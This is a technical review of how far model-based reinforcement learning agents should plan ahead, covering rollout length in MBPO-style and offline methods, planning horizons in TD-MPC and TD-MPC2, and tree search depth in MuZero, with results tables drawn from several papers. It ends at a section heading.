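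A developer can also train a second agent to set the rollout length. In *Adaptive Rollout Length for Model-Based RL Using Model-Free Deep RL* (2022), this agent learned from many training runs in simplified simulations, then adjusted the length while the first agent trained on the target task. It beat hand-designed schedules on two classic control problems, Mountain Car and Acrobot. Because it needs extra training runs, this approach is most practical when a simulation that takes little compute is available.

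Other methods stop each rollout when the ensemble's networks disagree too much. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) proves that, with rollouts cut this way, a policy that improves by more than a certain amount in the model also improves in rollouts of the same length under the real dynamics. This guarantee requires the model to be accurate only in the region where the rollouts stay.

*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) introduces Infoprop, a method that makes such rollouts longer. MBPO picks a random network for each prediction, so disagreement between the networks adds to the environment's own randomness, and imagined states spread out more than real ones would. Infoprop estimates how much of the variation comes from disagreement and removes that part from the prediction. It also tracks the uncertainty accumulated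 over the rollout, and stops when the uncertainty of either a single step or the whole rollout passes a limit.

Infoprop matched or beat the best earlier methods of this type on common robot benchmarks while using substantially longer rollouts, with a maximum of around 50 steps compared with 10 for the method in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*. However, it assumes that the networks' errors cancel out on average in the region where it uses them. If every network makes the same mistake, their predictions agree and the rollout continues.

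### When longer plans make values harder to learn

A longer horizon can hurt for reasons besides model error. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Plan Value Estimation* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduced MPPVE, an agent whose value function takes a real state and a plan of k actions, and estimates the return from carrying out the whole plan and then following the policy. The agent still uses the model to generate the plan, but it no longer has to evaluate actions in the inaccurate predicted states along the way.

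With 3-step plans, MPPVE produced better policy updates than MBPO. For each method, Lin and colleagues compared the direction of the updates computed from predicted rollouts with the direction of those computed from real ones. As the prediction error grew, more of MBPO's updates pointed more than 90 degrees away from the correct direction, until nearly all did. Very few of MPPVE's did, even when the error was large.

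They then tried plans of 1, 3, 5 and 10 steps on Hopper. Agents learned fastest at first with 3 and 5 steps, but training later became less stable with 5 and 10 steps than with 1 and 3. The 3-step agent did best overall. The value estimates for 5- and 10-step plans had a much larger average error, and the error varied more.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the value of a long plan is hard to fit. This is plausible because a 10-step plan gives the value function ten times as many action inputs as a single action. Model error may also have contributed, since the value function was trained partly on predicted rollouts. Either way, the result applies to value functions that take a whole plan as input. It doesn't show that rollouts longer than 3 steps are harmful in MBPO, whose value function takes one action at a time.

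### Training on rollouts of several hundred steps

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try actions in the real environment. This makes value errors harder to correct, because the policy tends to choose actions whose values are overestimated and never observes their real outcomes. Most offline methods address this by penalising actions that are rare in the data, and those that use a model usually keep rollouts short as well.

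In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) removed the penalty because it can also discourage good actions that are rare in the recordings. They found that without the penalty, their agent, NEUBAY, needed long rollouts to keep its value estimates from becoming far too high.

The reason is that the learner updates the value of every state in a rollout except the last. These updates pass an error in the last state's value back to the first state, multiplied by γ^H, like the value error at the end of a plan. With γ = 0.99, a 5-step rollout passes back 95% of the error, while a 256-step rollout passes back about 8%. Each update still uses only one predicted step, but over a long rollout the updates together make the first state's value depend mostly on predicted rewards.

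This helps only if the predicted rewards are reasonably accurate, so NEUBAY limits model error in several ways. The first is layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside each network to a fixed overall size. If the network has m hidden features and output weights W, a single step can change the predicted state by at most √m × ‖W‖, where ‖W‖ measures the size of the weights. The total change over H steps is at most H times that amount, so it can't grow exponentially. Predictions can still be wrong, but the limit prevents the runaway errors that make a long rollout useless. In a test on a simulated running robot, predictions without layer normalization began to diverge after about 10 steps, while predictions with it stayed within a reasonable range.

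NEUBAY also uses an ensemble of 100 networks, compared with MBPO's 7. It uses the same network for a whole rollout, treating that network as one possible version of the real environment. The policy has a memory, so it can learn to adapt to whichever version it is in. A larger ensemble covers more possible versions, and reducing the ensemble to 5 networks lowered the average score on 12 robot locomotion data sets from 80.1 to 65.9.

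NEUBAY also uses the ensemble to end rollouts, stopping each one when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. On 21 of 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the longest rollouts reached between 256 and 1,000 steps. The 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps.

Ni and colleagues shortened the rollouts by lowering the amount of disagreement they allowed. The table gives average scores when the limit is the maximum disagreement in the data or a lower percentile of it:

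| Benchmark | Maximum | 99.9th | 99th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 data sets) | 80.1 | 69.6 | 45.1 | 22.5 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9) | 64.7 | 58.8 | 36.3 | 16.7 |
| Object manipulation (3) | 42.2 | 17.8 | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| Maze navigation (4) | 43.2 | 35.8 | 38.4 | 32.7 |

Even a rollout that stayed as close to familiar states as the recordings do would exceed a 90th-percentile limit at about one step in ten, and so would last roughly 10 steps on average. With that limit, the score fell to 5 or below on 16 data sets. In these cases, the agent's value estimates were much higher than the returns it earned, which supports Ni and colleagues' explanation. However, a stricter limit also removes the less familiar states from training, so the test does not isolate the effect of rollout length.

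NEUBAY, which uses long rollouts, set new records on 7 of 33 data sets, but it averaged lower than the strongest competing method on both D4RL locomotion (80.1 versus 83.6) and NeoRL (64.7 versus 73.3). On one Hopper data set, adding a penalty for uncertainty raised NEUBAY's score from 54.2 to 105.8. Offline agents therefore have at least two ways to control value errors, long rollouts and uncertainty penalties, and a developer who uses a penalty may not need such long rollouts.

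### Longer rollouts for a robot arm

*Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an MBPO-style method to improve a vision-language-action model, which controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. This model stays fixed and proposes 50 actions at a time, and a small additional policy learns from imagined rollouts to correct them.

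On LIBERO Long, a set of multi-stage manipulation tasks, longer rollouts gave a higher success rate among the three lengths compared (10, 25 and 50 environment steps). With 50-step rollouts, the longest tested, the robot succeeded in 71.2% of attempts, compared with 52.0% for the original model.

The world model predicts 5 environment steps at once, so the three rollout lengths take only 2, 5 and 10 model predictions. Even the longest takes fewer than Dreamer's usual 15.

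Short rollouts also had two disadvantages in this experiment. The agent gets a reward only when it completes the task, so a 10-step rollout contains no reward unless it starts near the end of the task. The learner also gives the last prediction in each rollout no terminal value. With 2 predictions per rollout, half of the training examples therefore leave out all later rewards, compared with a tenth with 10 predictions. Other rollouts may pass through the same states and partly correct this, but short rollouts would probably do less harm to an agent that used a terminal value.

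### Whether the new results overturn the old advice

The newer results are compatible with what Janner and colleagues concluded about MBPO. Their agent kept collecting real experience, which could correct its value function, so it had less to gain from replacing value estimates with predicted rewards. NEUBAY could not correct its value estimates this way and had no penalty to keep them low. A less accurate value function favours a longer rollout, as in the general trade-off between model error and value error.

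The choice also depends on model quality. The best MBPO schedule on Hopper lengthened rollouts as the model improved, and NEUBAY's long rollouts depend on a model that doesn't diverge after 10 steps. But a good model doesn't by itself justify long rollouts, since 200-step rollouts did worse on Hopper even though the model seemed accurate enough. NEUBAY also stops each rollout separately rather than at a fixed length, so some rollouts can continue for hundreds of steps in familiar states while others end sooner.

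None of these studies varied model quality and rollout length together while keeping the learner the same. Tang and colleagues came close by comparing two models at their default rollout length of 50 steps. The model trained only on one-step prediction led to 61.4% success, compared with 71.2% for the one also trained on its own predictions. Repeating that comparison with 10- and 25-step rollouts would show whether the weaker model works best at a shorter length.

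For an agent that keeps collecting real experience, one-step rollouts are still a sensible starting point, because they take little compute and longer rollouts rarely perform much better. A developer can then compare the agent's value estimates with the returns it earns. If the estimates are much too high while the model remains accurate under the current policy, longer rollouts are worth trying, preferably with a rule that stops them when the ensemble's predictions diverge.

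## TD-MPC and short lookahead with a learned terminal value

TD-MPC plans 5 steps ahead and its successor, TD-MPC2, plans 3. Both use a learned terminal value to estimate the rewards after that. The evidence suggests that planning so few steps ahead often reduces performance only slightly. When these agents do badly, improving the terminal value is often more promising than lengthening the plan.

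### How TD-MPC chooses an action

With the default settings that Hansen and colleagues chose, TD-MPC makes each decision as follows:

1. Encode the current observation as a latent state, which has 50 numbers on most tasks.
2. Draw 512 sequences of 5 actions from bell curves, as PlaNet does, but with means that start from the previous plan, shifted by one step.
3. Add about 25 more sequences by letting a learned policy act in the model.
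4. Run every sequence through the model and compute its score.
5. Keep the 64 best sequences and refit the bell curves to them, giving more weight to higher scores.
6. After six rounds of steps 2 to 5, draw a sequence from the final bell curves and execute only its first action.

The score of an action sequence is the sum of its H discounted predicted rewards plus a discounted terminal value, γ^H Q(z_H, a_H), where z_H is the last predicted latent state. The value function Q estimates the return from taking action a_H in that state and following the learned policy afterwards. With H = 5, γ = 0.99 and a constant reward, the predicted rewards make up about 5% of the score and the terminal value makes up the rest.

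Each decision takes about 16,000 model predictions, compared with PlaNet's 120,000. Starting from the previous plan reduces the number of rounds the search needs.

### Why the horizon starts at one step

TD-MPC trains its model, reward predictor and value function together on recorded sequences of 5 steps. It encodes only the first observation, then predicts the later latent states from its own outputs. The loss includes the errors in reward, value and latent state at every step, and each step counts half as much as the one before.

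Early in training, the model is inaccurate and its errors would dominate a long plan. Hansen and colleagues therefore start with a planning horizon of 1 and raise it steadily to 5 over the first 25,000 decisions. The value function is also untrained at first, so they set its initial output to zero to keep it from biasing the first plans.

The opposite schedule worked best in Bhardwaj and colleagues' pole experiment, probably because their value function improved but their model did not. Whether a schedule should lengthen or shorten the horizon therefore depends on whether the model or the value function improves faster. TD-MPC2 uses a fixed horizon.

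### What happened with shorter plans and no planning

Hansen and colleagues compared TD-MPC with a planner that used the true simulator but had no terminal value. This planner planned 10 steps ahead, twice as far as TD-MPC. It did well on walking and running tasks but tended to fail when rewards were sparse. It also searched less than TD-MPC, with 200 action sequences in each of four rounds. But a larger search can't help much if no reward is reachable within 10 steps, because every plan gets the same score.

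They also changed the planning horizon or the number of search rounds in trained TD-MPC agents, without retraining, on five tasks. They mostly plotted the results without listing scores. On Quadruped Walk, where the agent controls a four-legged robot through 12 numbers per action, more planning generally led to a higher return. On tasks with simple dynamics, such as swinging up a pole on a cart, the amount of planning made little difference. On Quadruped Run, cutting the horizon from 5 steps to 1 caused no significant loss of performance and reduced the time per decision from about 20 milliseconds to 12.

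The agent can also skip planning and use its learned policy directly. This is nearly six times as fast but generally performs worse, and the gap tends to be larger on tasks with many action dimensions, including both quadruped tasks.

These results suggest that on Quadruped Run, planning helps mainly because it searches over actions, not because it looks far ahead. A one-step planner still compares hundreds of actions by the predicted reward and estimated value that follow each one. However, the agents had trained with plans of up to 5 steps, so an agent limited to one-step plans from the start might not learn as well.

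### The move from five steps to three

TD-MPC2 plans 3 steps ahead on all 104 tasks that Hansen and colleagues tested. They also changed the action repeat, so the lookahead in environment steps shrank on some tasks and grew slightly on others:

| Tasks | TD-MPC, 5 model steps | TD-MPC2, 3 model steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 40 | 6 |
| Cheetah and quadruped | 20 | 6 |
| Walker, humanoid and dog | 10 | 6 |
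| Meta-World (robot-arm manipulation) | 5 | 6 |

TD-MPC2 outperformed TD-MPC, DreamerV3 and the model-free method SAC in all four groups of tasks. A three-step horizon is therefore enough for strong performance on a wide range of control problems, but these results don't show that it is the best setting. The paper's summary of differences between TD-MPC and TD-MPC2 doesn't mention the shorter horizon, and the other changes were large. For example, TD-MPC2 has five times as many parameters and keeps its latent state within fixed limits to stabilise training.

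Many of the changes in TD-MPC2 improved the value function. It trains five value networks instead of two, and they hold about 3.2 million of the agent's 5.4 million parameters. The network that predicts the next latent state has 0.8 million. A better value function favours a shorter plan, so the move to 3 steps fits the trade-off between model error and value error.

Hansen and colleagues also varied how TD-MPC2 chooses its actions on three of their hardest tasks: making a dog run, making a humanoid walk and picking up varied objects with a robot arm. They report these results only in plots, so the paper gives no exact figure for how much planning adds to performance.

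### A sweep on fixed models

The horizon sweep in *HaM-World* is a cleaner test, because it changed only the planning horizon of trained agents. Their planner works much like TD-MPC's, and the effect of a longer plan varied greatly by task:

| Task | Return at 6 steps | Best return (horizon) | Return at 20 steps | Change from 6 to 20 | Planning time at 20 steps, relative to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
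| Swing up a pole on a cart | 58.9 | 63.6 (12) | 61.7 | +4.8% | 4.6× |
| Run as a cheetah | 184.4 | 196.2 (14) | 168.1 | −8.8% | 3.3× |
| Reach a target with an arm | 150.6 | 150.6 (6) | 126.0 | −16.3% | 3.3× |
| Spin an object with a finger | 254.0 | 254.0 (6) | 36.0 | −85.8% | 3.2× |

The improvements from longer plans are small and may be partly due to chance. The best horizon added 4.7 points on the pole task and 11.8 on the cheetah task, while the standard deviations across the three training runs at 6 steps were 3.8 and 8.4. Choosing the best of several horizons after seeing the results also tends to exaggerate the gain. The collapse on the finger task is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it.

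*HaM-World* attributes the losses to compounding prediction error, but that doesn't fully explain why they differ between tasks. After 20 steps, the model's squared error was higher on the reaching task (14.1) than on the finger task (11.6), yet the return fell much less on the reaching task. These errors are only roughly comparable, because each task has its own latent space. The size of the search doesn't explain the difference either. Both tasks take two numbers per action, so a 20-step plan has 40 numbers. The cheetah's plan has 120, and its return fell by only 9%. A developer would have had trouble predicting the finger result from either measure, which is a good reason to run a sweep of horizon lengths on each task.

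The sweep probably understates how far ahead an agent with a well-trained model can usefully plan. The agents had trained for only 100,000 environment steps, on sequences of 8 steps, so a 20-step plan was much longer than the sequences used in training. The search method also matters. Retraining the same agent with TD-MPC's search method lowered its return by 10% on the cheetah task and 9% on the finger task. The drop on the cheetah task was about as large as the drop from planning 20 steps ahead.

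### A model designed for longer predictions

Plans of 20 steps may work better with a different kind of model. *Efficient Dynamics Modeling in Interactive Environments with Koopman Theory* (Mondal, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2023) uses a model whose latent state changes linearly. At each step, the model multiplies every latent number by a learned factor and adds the effect of the action. Koopman theory is the mathematical basis for describing a complicated system this way, and the description generally needs many more latent numbers than the system has variables.

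The linear form makes the growth of errors easy to control. If every factor is slightly below 1 in size, a disturbance to the latent state shrinks at each step, which corresponds to L below 1 in the error bound. The same property keeps the training gradients from exploding. Mondal and colleagues found that training an ordinary network became unstable on sequences longer than 10 steps, while their linear model could be trained on much longer ones. The linear model was also considerably more accurate at predicting 100 steps ahead on recordings of simulated robots.

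The paper also reports that TD-MPC with the linear model and a horizon of 20 steps gave encouraging results against the original agent, whose default horizon is 5. This counts against any general rule that plans should last only a few steps. But the model changed along with the horizon, so the comparison can't show how much the longer plan contributed.

### Errors that begin in the encoder

Replanning can't remove an error in the latent state from which each plan starts. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in TD-MPC2 by training agents on ordinary camera images and testing them with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting and camera positions. These changes distort the encoded state, and the model carries the distortion through the whole plan.

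The earlier error bound can include this effect. If the encoder's error is ε₀, it adds at most L^k × ε₀ to the total error after k steps. With L = 1.1, that limit is about 1.3ε₀ after 3 steps and 6.7ε₀ after 20. A short plan limits this growth but doesn't remove the encoder's initial error.

Under the altered conditions, TD-MPC2 averaged 599 points on six robot-control tasks. DrQ-v2, a model-free agent that makes no rollouts, averaged 626. The small difference suggests that the encoder caused most of the drop in performance and that errors compounding over the rollout added little, though the two agents may have performed differently on ordinary images.

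VIGOR addresses both sources of error. It heavily alters half of the images in each training batch, then trains the model to predict the same future latent states from them as it would from nearly unaltered images. It also trains the encoder to give both versions of an image similar latent states. VIGOR averaged 778, an improvement that Park and colleagues achieved without changing TD-MPC2's planner.

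### How value errors mislead the planner

The planner picks high-scoring plans, so it tends to select those whose terminal values are too high. If 500 plans were equally good and their terminal values had independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring plan would be overrated by about 3. Real errors are less independent because similar plans end in similar states, but the planner also concentrates each new round of search around the plans that scored best.

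If every score is within ε of the truth, the chosen plan can be at most 2ε worse than the best one available, which happens when the planner overrates the chosen plan by ε and underrates the best plan by ε. An error of ε_v in the terminal value changes a plan's score by γ^H × ε_v. With γ = 0.99, extending the plan from 3 steps to 20 reduces γ^H only from 0.97 to 0.82, so a longer plan does little to reduce the effect of a poor value function.

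If the agent keeps collecting experience, acting on an overrated plan should eventually correct the estimate, but a mismatch between the planner and the learned policy can prevent this. The planner chooses the agent's actions, but the training target for Q is computed using the policy's choice of next action, because running the planner for every training example would be too slow. If the policy prefers an action that the planner never takes, the agent never observes its result. The action's estimated value can then stay wrong, and the error can spread to the values of earlier states, which the planner uses to score plans.

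### Fixing the value function instead of lengthening the plan

Several recent methods reduce this mismatch by keeping the policy close to the planner. One of them, TD-M(PC)², penalises the policy for choosing actions that the planner was unlikely to try. Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, built an agent called PL-MPC on this method and made three further changes:

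- The training target for the value function adds up three rewards before it relies on the next value estimate, instead of one. It uses recorded rewards where they are available and predicted rewards after that.
- The planner lowers a plan's terminal value when the value networks disagree about it. The penalty is at most half the standard deviation of their estimates.
- The policy also learns to imitate the actions that the planner took, with more weight on episodes that earned a high return.

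PL-MPC still plans 3 steps ahead and uses the same kind of model and search. The table gives average returns on six of the 13 tasks with a simulated humanoid robot:

| Task | TD-MPC2 | TD-M(PC)² | PL-MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 196 | 852 | 658 |
| Slide | 210 | 902 | 910 |
| Pole | 156 | 874 | 879 |
| Sit (hard version) | 744 | 821 | 635 |
| Hurdle | 86 | 199 | 466 |
| Balance (hard version) | 102 | 98 | 387 |

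On the first three tasks, TD-M(PC)² scored more than four times as high as TD-MPC2. Some of this gain may come from longer training, since the TD-MPC2 agents trained for 2 million steps and the others for 3 million. PL-MPC, which planned only 3 steps ahead, also scored far above TD-MPC2 on these tasks, so short lookahead probably did not cause TD-MPC2's lower scores.

The three further changes gave less consistent results. PL-MPC beat TD-M(PC)² on eight of the 13 tasks and did worse on five. Its largest gains were on the hurdle and balance tasks, where results also varied greatly between training runs. Boyalakuntla and colleagues removed one change at a time on these two tasks:

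| Version | Balance (hard version) | Hurdle |
|---|---|---|
| Full PL-MPC | 387 | 466 |
| Without three-reward targets | 186 | 530 |
| Without the disagreement penalty | 206 | 296 |
| Without weighted imitation | 272 | 231 |

Removing the disagreement penalty lowered the average on both tasks, which supports the idea that the planner had been exploiting unreliable values. The three-reward targets seemed to help with balancing but not with hurdles. The smaller differences are not reliable because each version had only three training runs and standard deviations were as high as 275.

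Boyalakuntla and colleagues also cite experiments by Palenicek and colleagues, who found that adding more predicted rewards to value targets brought diminishing gains even with a perfect model.

A developer can add a disagreement penalty to a trained agent without retraining it. Hansen and colleagues tested one on a version of TD-MPC2 that had learned 80 tasks from recorded data, penalising disagreement between the value networks at every step of the plan. A moderate penalty raised the average score from 56.5 to 62.0, but a penalty ten times as strong lowered it to 44.1.

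## How deep MuZero's tree search needs to go

MuZero searches a tree of possible actions and follows some lines much further than others, whereas TD-MPC looks the same number of steps ahead along every plan. On most tasks researchers have tested, limiting the tree to two steps during training does little harm to performance. Depth matters most consistently in Go, but even there MuZero learns a reasonably strong policy with a two-step limit.

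### How MuZero builds its tree

MuZero trains three networks together. The representation network turns recent observations into a latent state. The dynamics network predicts the reward and the next latent state from the current latent state and an action. The prediction network estimates a latent state's value and a policy, which gives a probability for each action. The latent state doesn't have to resemble the real environment, as long as these predictions are accurate.

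To choose an action, MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation has five steps:

1. Start at the root, which is the latent state of the current observation.
2. At each position already in the tree, take the action with the highest score.
3. On reaching an untried action, predict its reward and the next latent state, and add that state to the tree as a new position.
4. Estimate the new position's value and policy.
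5. Add the discounted rewards along the path to the discounted value of the new position, and use the total to update the average return of every action on the path.

After the last simulation, MuZero favours the actions that the search tried most often at the root. The score in step 2 is approximately

Q(a) + 1.25 × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)).

Q(a) is the average return of action a so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and P(a) is the probability the policy gives it. N is the total number of times the search has chosen an action at this position, and n(a) is the number of times it has chosen a. Suppose N is 49 and the search has never tried a certain action, so its Q is 0. If the policy gives that action a probability of 50%, its score is about 4.4 and the search will try it. At 1%, its score is only about 0.09 and the search will probably pass it over. The policy therefore strongly influences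 which parts of the tree the search reaches.

A simulation that ends 7 steps from the root is equivalent to a 7-step plan with a terminal value. MuZero estimates each action's value by averaging over many such plans of different lengths.

In training, the model replays five recorded actions from a real observation and learns to predict the rewards, the values and how often the search chose each action. The value target is the final result in board games, and ten recorded rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows in Atari games. Since the policy learns to imitate the search and then guides later searches, small improvements can accumulate.

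### Why the number of simulations doesn't set the depth

The more actions the search tries at each position, the less deep it can go with a given number of simulations. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Ota, Osa and colleagues, 2026) reports about 42 legal moves per position in 9×9 Go, so examining every sequence of one or two moves would take about 1,800 simulations. In Sokoban, a puzzle game with five actions, it would take only 30.

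In *OptionZero*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured the trees that MuZero built with 50 simulations in 26 Atari games. The average depth was 14.5 steps, almost three times the five steps over which MuZero usually trains its model. The deepest tree in each game averaged 48.5 steps, so the search sometimes used nearly all its simulations on a single sequence of actions.

Simulation counts from different agents may not be comparable. *TransZero* (2025) introduces a version of MuZero that adds two or three layers of positions per simulation. On a simple spacecraft-landing task, this version needed about as much experience as MuZero to learn, but used 2 simulations per action instead of 50. Its trees on that task could reach a depth of at most about six steps.

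### More search time in Go and Atari

Schrittwieser and colleagues gave trained MuZero agents more time to search. In Go, playing strength kept rising up to 10 seconds per move, about 100 times the search time used in training. MuZero played as well as its predecessor AlphaZero did with the same search time, although AlphaZero searches with the exact rules of the game. Errors in MuZero's learned model therefore did little to weaken its play in Go, even in very large searches.

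In Atari games, MuZero's average score rose only slightly with more simulations, levelled off at around 100 and then fell a little. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this is because the model is less accurate in Atari. The policy may also have already learned most of what the search could add, since MuZero still performed well when it chose actions from the policy alone.

Neither test isolates depth, because a larger search can examine more alternatives at each step as well as longer sequences.

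### What MuZero uses its search for

Hamrick and colleagues tested whether MuZero needs its search mainly for learning or for acting. They used eight tasks:

- the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero
- Minipacman, a small version of Ms. Pacman with randomly generated mazes
- Sokoban, where a wrong move can make a puzzle unsolvable
- 9×9 Go
- three robot-control tasks: swinging up an acrobot, running as a cheetah and standing as a humanoid

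MuZero normally searches to produce its training targets, to choose actions while collecting experience, and to choose actions in the final test. Hamrick and colleagues trained versions that used the full search for only some of these purposes. For the others, they used a one-step search to produce training targets and the policy alone to choose actions. They measured performance on a scale where an untrained agent is 0 and full MuZero is 100.

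The MuZero version with only a one-step search for its training targets had a median score of 46.7. The table shows the effect of adding the full search for training targets, collecting experience, or both. None of these versions used search in the final test.

| Task | Training targets only | Collecting experience only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
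| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| 9×9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

Searching during the final test as well as during training raises the median from 90.3 to 100, so most of the benefit of the full search comes during training. An agent that doesn't search when it acts, such as Dreamer, can still depend on lookahead during training.

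Go and Acrobot are clear exceptions. In Go, using search in the final test raised the agent's win rate from 40% to 72% against Pachi, a program that plays at a strong amateur level. On Acrobot, it tripled the reward, from about 203 to 620.

The version that used search only to produce its training targets learned nothing on Acrobot, where rewards are rare. It earned some reward when Hamrick and colleagues also trained the model to reconstruct its observations, so a poor model was part of the problem. This extra training didn't change the overall pattern across the five tasks where they tried it.

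### Limiting the depth of the tree

Hamrick and colleagues trained agents with search trees limited to 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps, or with no depth limit. They kept the number of simulations per action fixed for each task. When a simulation reached the limit, it stopped and used the value network's estimate of later rewards.

Limiting the depth of the search tree made little difference in most tasks. Even in Sokoban and Go, two-step trees gave reasonable performance. The paper plots the scores without listing them, but it reports how consistently they rose or fell with depth as a rank correlation. A value of 1 would mean that a deeper tree always went with a higher score, and −1 that it always went with a lower one.

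| Task | Simulations per action | Correlation between depth limit and score |
|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go | 150 | 0.96 |
| Sokoban | 25 | 0.59 |
| Acrobot | 50 | 0.55 |
| Ms. Pacman | 50 | 0.52 |
| Humanoid | 50 | −0.01 |
| Cheetah | 50 | −0.14 |
| Hero | 50 | −0.27 |
| Minipacman | 10 | −0.88 |

Deeper trees helped on the first four tasks and hurt in Minipacman. The other three correlations are too weak to distinguish from chance. Deeper trees may hurt in Minipacman because the ghosts move partly at random, while MuZero's model predicts only one outcome for each action. The correlations don't measure the size of the effect, so limiting trees to two steps could reduce performance in Go only modestly, despite the correlation of 0.96.

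Careful exploration deep in the tree mattered even less. In one version, the search used its scoring rule only at the root and sampled actions from the policy below it. This had no detectable effect except in Go, where the evidence for one was borderline.

Two steps can be enough partly because the value network learns from much longer stretches of real experience. Its training targets included 10 recorded rewards in the Atari games and 30 to 50 in the robot-control tasks.

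In this experiment, the agents searched only during training, and Hamrick and colleagues tested the resulting policies without search. The results therefore show how deep MuZero needs to search to learn a good policy, but not how deep it needs to search when choosing moves at test time. This gap matters most in Go and Acrobot, where search at test time helped most.

Hamrick and colleagues studied agents trained on one task at a time, in environments that were mostly deterministic and fully observable. They suspect that many popular benchmarks, possibly including Sokoban, don't require sophisticated reasoning. If so, shallow search may do well partly because the tests are too easy.

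### Model errors and value errors

*Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026) divides the error of a tree search into model error, value error and error from a limited number of simulations, much as Sikchi and colleagues did for plans with a terminal value. Rewards in board games usually aren't discounted, so γ^H stays at 1 and depth alone doesn't shrink the value error. A deeper search can still help if positions nearer the end of the game are easier to judge.

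Hamrick and colleagues tried to separate these errors by changing how trained agents searched. They ran these tests on every task except Go.

The first experiment raised the number of simulations to as many as 625, at least 12 times the usual number. With 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the agents' usual search. Scores improved slightly in Acrobot and Sokoban but fell in Minipacman. Compounding model error is a likely cause of the overall drop, but a larger search also has more chances to find positions with overestimated values.

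Replacing the learned model with the true simulator removes model error but keeps the learned values and policy. With 25, 125 or 625 simulations, the median gain over ordinary MuZero was only about 2 points. At 625 simulations, the true simulator outperformed the learned model by roughly 7 points, so model error hurt performance somewhat in very large searches. In Ms. Pacman, however, the score more than doubled at 625 simulations. That gain may be exaggerated, because the simulator tracks when the ghosts will stop being edible, which the agent can't see.

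The last test replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which examines every action at one depth before going deeper and ignores the policy. Performance fell sharply, even with the true simulator. In Sokoban, five simulations are enough to try each action once and pick the one with the highest value, but an agent that did this performed much worse than one that followed the policy without any search. Because the simulator makes no errors, inaccurate value estimates must have caused the poor performance. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that these estimates are least accurate for actions the policy rarely takes.

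The breadth-first search probably made the collapse worse because it keeps the highest value it finds instead of an average, so a single overrated position can decide the move. An overrated plan can mislead TD-MPC similarly.

Value errors can be much less harmful in other searches. *Searching Beyond the Data* (2026) studied a program that picks teams of characters for a simulated multiplayer game. Replacing its learned values with the true ones improved its results by 1.6 points on average, and by up to 6 points in some simulated worlds. The program didn't overestimate its teams on average, so value errors can worsen a search's choices even when they don't inflate its estimates overall.

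### Why the policy keeps the search in familiar territory

MuZero's model is also less reliable for actions the agent is unlikely to choose. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared the model's predicted rewards with the real ones in pole balancing, spacecraft landing and the Atari game Breakout. Errors were close to zero over very short horizons but grew steadily up to the 5 or 10 steps used in training, even for the agent's own policy, and were larger for unlikely action sequences.

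Searching deeper with a learned model won't improve the policy much if the model can't identify better policies. In pole balancing and spacecraft landing, models from early in training gave very inaccurate evaluations of the better policies that the same agents learned later.

He et al. made MuZero's search treat all actions as equally likely instead of following the policy. This search failed completely on spacecraft landing and Breakout with the learned model, but did much better with the true model. When the search followed the policy, planning with the learned model outperformed the policy alone in pole balancing and spacecraft landing, but not in Breakout.

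These tests probably understate how useful MuZero's search is in practice. To isolate the model, He and colleagues replaced the value network with random rollouts, which made the search rely on the model for up to 16, 32 or 128 steps, depending on the task. Ordinary MuZero, with its value network, played substantially better with search than without it on all three tasks.

Together with the breadth-first test, this explains why the policy matters so much to the search. The policy keeps the search near situations the agent has experienced, where the model and value estimates are more accurate. However, this also makes the search less likely to discover a good but unfamiliar plan.

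The model's accuracy also helps explain why search time helped more in Go than in Atari. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained an extra network to turn MuZero's latent states back into images. In 9×9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row), the predicted boards became blurry after 20 steps but still followed the course of the real game. In three Atari games, the predictions drifted much further from the real game beyond the five steps used in training. Planning may still work when the images are blurry, since MuZero can ignore details that don't affect the reward. Guei and colleagues found that the search could make up for many of the model's errors, although very large trees could still weaken play.

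### Deeper search with multi-step actions

OptionZero, an agent developed by Huang and colleagues, searches deeper without more simulations. It learns short sequences of actions that it often takes together, and it can add a whole sequence to the tree in one simulation. Allowing sequences of up to three actions raised the average tree depth from 14.5 to 20.7 steps and the average score from 923% to 1,054% of the human level. With sequences of up to six, the average depth reached 24.9 steps, but the average score was slightly lower, at 1,026%.

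These scores don't show that depth caused the improvement, because OptionZero also trains on the sequences and carries them out in the game. The results in Hero suggest that using depth selectively may matter more. As the maximum sequence length rose from one action to six, the average tree depth fell from 22.3 steps to 12.2, while the score rose from about 13,600 to 19,900. The deepest tree grew from 50 steps to 276, so the agent used shallow searches most of the time and very deep ones occasionally.

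### Learning board games with little or no search

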